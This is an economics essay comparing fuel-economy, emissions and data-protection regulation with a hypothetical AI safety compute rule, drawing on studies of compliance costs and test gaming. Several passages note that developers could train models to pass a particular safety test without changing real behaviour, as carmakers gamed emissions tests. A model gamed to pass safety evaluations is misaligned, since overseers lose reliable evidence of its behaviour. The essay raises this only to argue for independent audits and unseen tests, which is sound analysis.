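Rules on fuel economy and personal data resemble an AI safety requirement more closely than mergers or tariffs do. Both kinds of rule make firms meet a technical standard while the product is changing quickly, and meeting it can mean giving up something customers want. Some of these rules are old enough for economists to compare what governments expected with what firms did.

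### Cars that gained power instead of mileage

Between 1980 and 2006, the average fuel economy of new vehicles in the United States rose by just over 15 percent, while their weight rose by 26 percent and their horsepower by 107 percent, according to MIT News. Engineers had made cars much more efficient, but carmakers used most of the improvement to sell bigger and faster ones. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2011) estimated how much fuel economy they gave up.

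Knittel had no data on what each car cost to make. Instead, he estimated which combinations of mileage, weight and power a carmaker could offer if it spent a fixed amount on the relevant technology. For passenger cars, the result was roughly

ln(mileage) = T − 0.42 ln(weight) − 0.26 ln(horsepower) − 0.05 ln(torque) + other features,

where T is a separate constant for each year and torque is the engine's turning force. T rises as technology improves. If weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, mileage could have risen by nearly 60 percent by 2006.

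The equation also shows how much performance a carmaker gives up to meet a standard. Raising mileage by 10 percent by reducing power alone requires cutting horsepower by about 30 percent. But T rose by about 1.9 percent a year on average, so a carmaker that held weight and power constant would get the same 10 percent in about five years. The carmaker then goes five years without any growth in power, which is similar to measuring the capability cost of an AI rule as a delay.

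Knittel used these estimates to judge whether American carmakers could meet the Obama administration's requirement of an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. The table gives the average mileage in 2016 if buyers chose the same mix of cars and light trucks as in 2006.

| Technical progress after 2006 | Weight and power stay at 2006 levels | Half the growth since 1980 reversed | Weight and power return to 1980 levels |
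|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 29.5 | 33.1 |
| Average for 1980–2006 | 30.9 | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| Fast | 34.1 | 38.9 | 43.7 |

A forecaster who assumed no progress would have concluded that even returning to the weight and power of 1980 would not meet the standard. With average progress, reversing half the growth in weight and power since then very nearly meets it.

A standard may also speed up technical progress, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the early 1980s, while the standard for cars was rising quickly, their technology improved by about 3.5 percent a year, almost twice the average. But gasoline was also expensive in those years, and Knittel found that progress was more reliably related to gasoline prices than to the standard. For light trucks, the correlation between progress and changes in their own standard was only 0.05.

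An economist could fit a similar equation to AI models, with resistance to jailbreaks in place of mileage and capability in place of horsepower. The yearly constants would show how quickly developers were learning to provide both. However, the best developers may be good at both, which would hide the trade-off. Knittel faced the same problem with carmakers, but he had about 27,000 observations of cars and trucks and could add a constant for each manufacturer. Adding these constants changed his results very little.

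The equation describes what carmakers could build, not what buyers would choose, so it can't be used to estimate the standard's cost. In *The Elusive Effects of CAFE Standards*, Small simulated the American rules with a modified version of the Department of Energy's forecasting model. The results depended especially on oil prices and on how much buyers valued future fuel savings.

### What a loophole revealed about the price

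Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, estimated that cost without modelling buyers. American law gave carmakers a bonus for vehicles that could run on either gasoline or a fuel made mostly of ethanol. Their official mileage was far better than their real mileage because the law assumed that they used the ethanol fuel half the time and counted each gallon of it as only 0.15 gallons.

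Suppose a carmaker's vehicles all use 5 gallons per 100 miles, or 20 miles per gallon. On the ethanol fuel they would use about 6.7 gallons, which the law counts as 1. A converted vehicle's official consumption is therefore the average of 5 and 1, or 3 gallons. The carmaker can raise its official average to 21 miles per gallon, or 4.76 gallons per 100 miles, by converting 12 percent of its vehicles. If each conversion costs $150, the average cost is $18 per vehicle sold.

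If the carmaker could actually improve mileage by the same amount for $10 per vehicle, it would do that and convert fewer vehicles. If the improvement cost $30, it would convert more. A carmaker that does some of each must therefore face about the same cost for both, so we can use the known cost of conversion to estimate the cost of better mileage.

Using this method, Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers $9 to $27 per vehicle. In an earlier draft, they estimated $8 to $18 and noted that this was considerably lower than other recent estimates, which came from structural models. The low figures are plausible because a carmaker could instead miss the standard and pay a fine of $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon of shortfall.

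The method works only for a carmaker that can still choose how much to use the loophole. The law capped the bonus, and for a carmaker at the cap, we can infer only that real improvements cost at least as much as conversions. The estimate also applies only to a small tightening of the standard. Raising the standard by 10 miles per gallon would probably cost much more than ten times as much as raising it by 1, because carmakers would run out of cheap improvements.

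A bonus in an AI rule could be just as informative. Suppose the 25 percent rule counted each unit of compute that a developer donated to outside safety researchers as two units. The developer could earn one unit of credit by donating half a unit or by using a whole unit for its own safety research. If it did both, its own safety research would have to return about half the value of the compute it used, assuming the developer gained nothing from the outside researchers' findings. Economists need to know this return to estimate the rule's capability cost, and they have no other good way to observe it.

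### Emissions that fell on paper

In 2007 the European Commission announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars of 130 grams per kilometre, with an allowance for heavier cars. The limit would take full effect in 2015 and was meant to cut emissions by 18 percent. The studies behind the proposal listed technologies carmakers could adopt and how much each would add to the cost of a car.

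Official emissions fell by 14 percent in the first four years, and most carmakers met the limit well before they had to. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert 2020) used Knittel's method and attributed all of the fall to what looked like better technology, rather than to smaller cars or higher sales of the cleanest models. This seemed to confirm the forecast.

Reynaert then repeated the analysis with emissions calculated from drivers' fuel purchases and odometer readings. After the announcement, progress was about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before in the official figures, but only about 0.7 points faster on the road. Reynaert concluded that about 70 percent of the extra improvement came from gaming the official test. Carmakers taped over gaps in the test car's body, fitted special tyres and installed software that ran the engine differently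 during the test.

Reynaert estimated a structural model of buyers and carmakers, then simulated the market with and without the limit to separate its effect from that of changes in national car taxes.

| | Cut in carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|
| The policy's aim | 18% |
| Simulated effect on the road | 5% |
| Simulated effect with one limit for all cars, whatever their weight | 11% |

The single limit does better because it would lead carmakers to change their prices and sell more small cars, which does reduce emissions. Under the actual rule, many small cars did little to help a carmaker comply, because lighter cars faced a stricter target. Germany, whose carmakers sell heavier cars, had lobbied for a weight allowance, while France and Italy had opposed it.

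Reynaert estimated buyers' preferences and carmakers' costs from data up to 2007, before the limit could affect them. The gap between official and real emissions had been steady until then, so those data showed no sign of the later gaming. Reynaert had to get the 70 percent figure from carmakers' later behaviour. A forecaster in 2007 could have estimated the same model correctly and still expected real emissions to fall by far more than they did.

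Gaming also made the rule cheaper. Reynaert calculated that stricter enforcement would have cost buyers and carmakers more, but would have made the policy worthwhile because emissions would have fallen much further. The capability cost of an AI safety rule could likewise be lower than expected because developers had relabelled existing work or trained their models to pass a particular safety test. An economist who measured only the cost would wrongly treat the low figure as a success.

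### What a data-protection law cost firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires firms to keep personal data secure, report breaches, and correct or delete people's data on request. This makes data more expensive to hold, but most of the extra cost doesn't appear on any bill. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) inferred that cost from how firms changed their use of cloud computing.

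"Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production: Evidence from the GDPR" uses a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that used only European data centres with similar firms that used only American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

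To turn these changes into a cost, Demirer and colleagues assumed that a firm combines computation C and data D into "information" I, which it uses to make its products:

I = (ωC^ρ + D^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here ω measures how productively the firm uses computation, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The function has the same form as the one economists use for AI research, with data in place of researchers. Demirer and colleagues used differences in cloud prices to estimate an elasticity of 0.32 in manufacturing, 0.41 in services and 0.44 in software. Firms therefore can't easily use computation in place of data, which explains why processing fell along with storage.

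The next step was to find the rise in the cost of data that would explain firms' behaviour. If data becomes more expensive by a fraction λ, a firm that minimises its costs multiplies its computation per unit of data by (1 + λ)^σ. Suppose σ is 0.4 and a firm's computation per unit of data rises by 8 percent relative to similar American firms. Then

1 + λ = 1.08^(1/0.4) = 1.21,

so the firm behaves as if data had become 21 percent more expensive. Across all firms, Demirer and colleagues estimated an average increase of 22.4 percent. It was about 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest.

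This calculation assumes that, without the GDPR, computing technology would have followed the same trend in each European industry as in its American counterpart. It also assumes that the law didn't change how productively each firm used computation. If the law led firms to do more with less data, the calculation would count that improvement as a cost. The estimates for individual firms are also noisy, and data appeared to become cheaper for about 15 percent of firms.

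### One result, several headlines

Most firms spend little on data, so a 22 percent increase adds little to their total costs. The next table shows the same estimated effect as a share of larger and larger totals.

| Increase caused by the GDPR | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Cost of data and computation together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
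| All variable production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Euros a year | 4.0 billion | 12.5 billion | 1.6 billion |

Data accounts for only 23 percent of what firms spend on data and computation, which together make up about 12 percent of costs in software and 3 percent in manufacturing. The percentage increase in costs therefore shrinks at each step, but the total is €18.1 billion a year. Costs rise by the largest percentage in software, though service firms pay the most overall because services make up most of the economy.

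The abstract of *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* has changed more than the paper's findings. In October 2023, it reported increases of 20 percent in the cost of data and 4 percent in the cost of information. The effect on software firms' total production costs, about 0.5 percent, appeared only in the main text. The December 2024 abstract replaced the 4 percent figure with an increase of 0.1 to 0.5 percent in production costs. The February 2026 version gives increases of 22 percent in the cost of data and 0.1 to 0.6 percent in production costs. Someone who read only the 2023 abstract could easily have come away with an estimate of the law's cost several times higher than someone who read only the 2024 one.

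The last step in the calculation is the weakest because the cloud records don't show firms' total costs. Demirer and colleagues instead took the share spent on information from industry surveys, and the elasticity between information and other inputs from a study of French firms. With other plausible values, the increase for software firms ranges from 0.29 to 1.57 percent.

The percentages would shrink much less for frontier AI developers. The 25 percent rule could make compute for a developer's own purposes about a third more expensive. If compute is two thirds of the developer's research spending, its research costs would rise by about 22 percent before it adjusts. The effect on production costs in software was less than a thirtieth of that.

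### The apps that never appeared

Demirer and colleagues studied only firms that had used the cloud provider for a full year well before the GDPR took effect. Their estimates therefore leave out firms that would have started later but never did. They also leave out fixed costs, such as hiring a data-protection officer, which can keep a small firm from starting.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a structural model of which apps people use and which apps developers release, they estimated that the law reduced the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

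The loss is this large because nobody can predict which apps will succeed. If developers could, they would cancel only the failures, and users would hardly notice. When half of all new apps never appear, the missing ones include some that would have become very popular. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison of cloud customers, because the law affected apps throughout the store and left no clear comparison group. Google also tightened its own requirements for apps in 2018, which may explain some of the fall in new apps.

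The two studies can both be right. A law can add less than 1 percent to the costs of established firms and still prevent many new products. A safety rule for AI could have the same effects if it required every company that trained a model to do expensive testing. The 25 percent rule would apply only to frontier developers, but it might discourage smaller companies from growing large enough to fall under it.

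### How accurate official forecasts have been

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official cost forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

Forecasts of total cost were too high mostly because the rules achieved less than expected. Total cost is the cost per unit of improvement multiplied by the number of units. The two main agencies often forecast the cost per unit accurately, and their errors were about as likely to be too low as too high. The high totals therefore don't show that regulators usually exaggerate the difficulty of complying.

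For example, suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter, but 20 already have one and 10 ignore the rule. The total cost is $70 million instead of $100 million, even though the forecast cost per filter was correct. The benefits are also 30 percent smaller than expected. Europe's emission limit cost less than honest compliance would have, for much the same reason.

Innovation mattered most for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Regulators consistently overestimated the unit costs of these rules, probably because firms could look for cheaper methods. This suggests that a cost forecast for an AI rule is more likely to be too high if the rule sets a safety result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. The 25 percent rule fixes the amount of compute, so developers can save money only by getting more value from the safety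 research or using their remaining compute better.

Later reviews found less of a pattern. In 2005, the White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules and found that costs had been lower than forecast for 16, higher for 12 and about right for another 12. Harrington (2006) extended that review and found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. Economists at the Environmental Protection Agency later studied several of its rules in detail and saw signs that the agency had overestimated some costs, but they had too little data for a firm conclusion. Firms rarely record what a rule costs them separately from their other spending, so the "actual" costs in these reviews are often estimates too.

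Regulators can get even simple quantities badly wrong. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of the time and money people spend on government paperwork. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models report to it every quarter. It expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups objected that this estimate was much too low. Even an accurate estimate would cover only the time spent on reporting, not any loss of capability.

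### A claim about all regulation

In *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020) estimated that the growth of federal regulation since 1980 had reduced US economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. They calculated that the economy would have been about 25 percent larger by 2012 if the amount of regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

"The Cumulative Cost of Regulations" measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the federal rulebook and estimating which industries each passage applied to. It then estimated a structural model of 22 industries, in which firms invest to improve their products and regulation can distort those investments, and solved the model with regulation frozen at its 1980 level.

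Unlike adding up separate forecasts, their approach can include the effects of rules on investment and on one another. But a small error in a growth rate compounds into a large one over 32 years. If the true effect were 0.2 points a year, the economy would have been only about 6 or 7 percent larger.

Critics such as Short (2018), in *The Trouble with Counting*, argue that word counts are a poor guide to the burden of rules. A single "must" can require a firm to keep a form on file or to rebuild a factory. Some rules also support growth, for instance by making contracts or financial markets more reliable.

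*Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) used the same kind of word counts but found little evidence of the expected damage. Industries with more regulation, or faster growth in regulation, did not have larger declines in new firms and job turnover. This doesn't directly disprove the 0.8-point figure, because the two studies measured different outcomes, but it does make the figure hard to accept on the strength of one model.

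A similar claim about AI would be even weaker. If an economist compared the number of requirements in AI laws with the pace of progress, the result would depend on how the model separated the effects of the laws from those of everything else that changed in the same years. A rule about incident reports might also count the same as a rule that takes a quarter of a developer's compute.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

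AI developers, like carmakers, can use technical progress either to improve performance or to meet a standard. They can also do well on an official test without changing how their products behave in ordinary use. A forecast of a rule's cost therefore needs an estimate of how fast the technology would improve without the rule, and a second, independent measure of compliance. Fuel purchases provided that measure for cars, and for AI it might come from safety tests that developers haven't seen and audits of how they use their compute.

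Measurements are much better for cars than for AI. A mile per gallon meant the same thing in 1980 and 2006, while AI benchmarks soon become too easy. Knittel could compare hundreds of new car models every year, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Demirer and colleagues could compare European firms with thousands of American ones. Foreign developers might serve as a comparison group for a U.S. AI rule, but the rule would affect them too, because they buy from some of the same chip makers and learn from American research.

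A loss of performance can also accumulate in AI, unlike in cars. A developer with a weaker model has less help with its research, whereas a carmaker that sells a less powerful car can still design the next one just as quickly. Even a study that measured a safety rule's first year perfectly could therefore find a small loss of capability that grew in later years.
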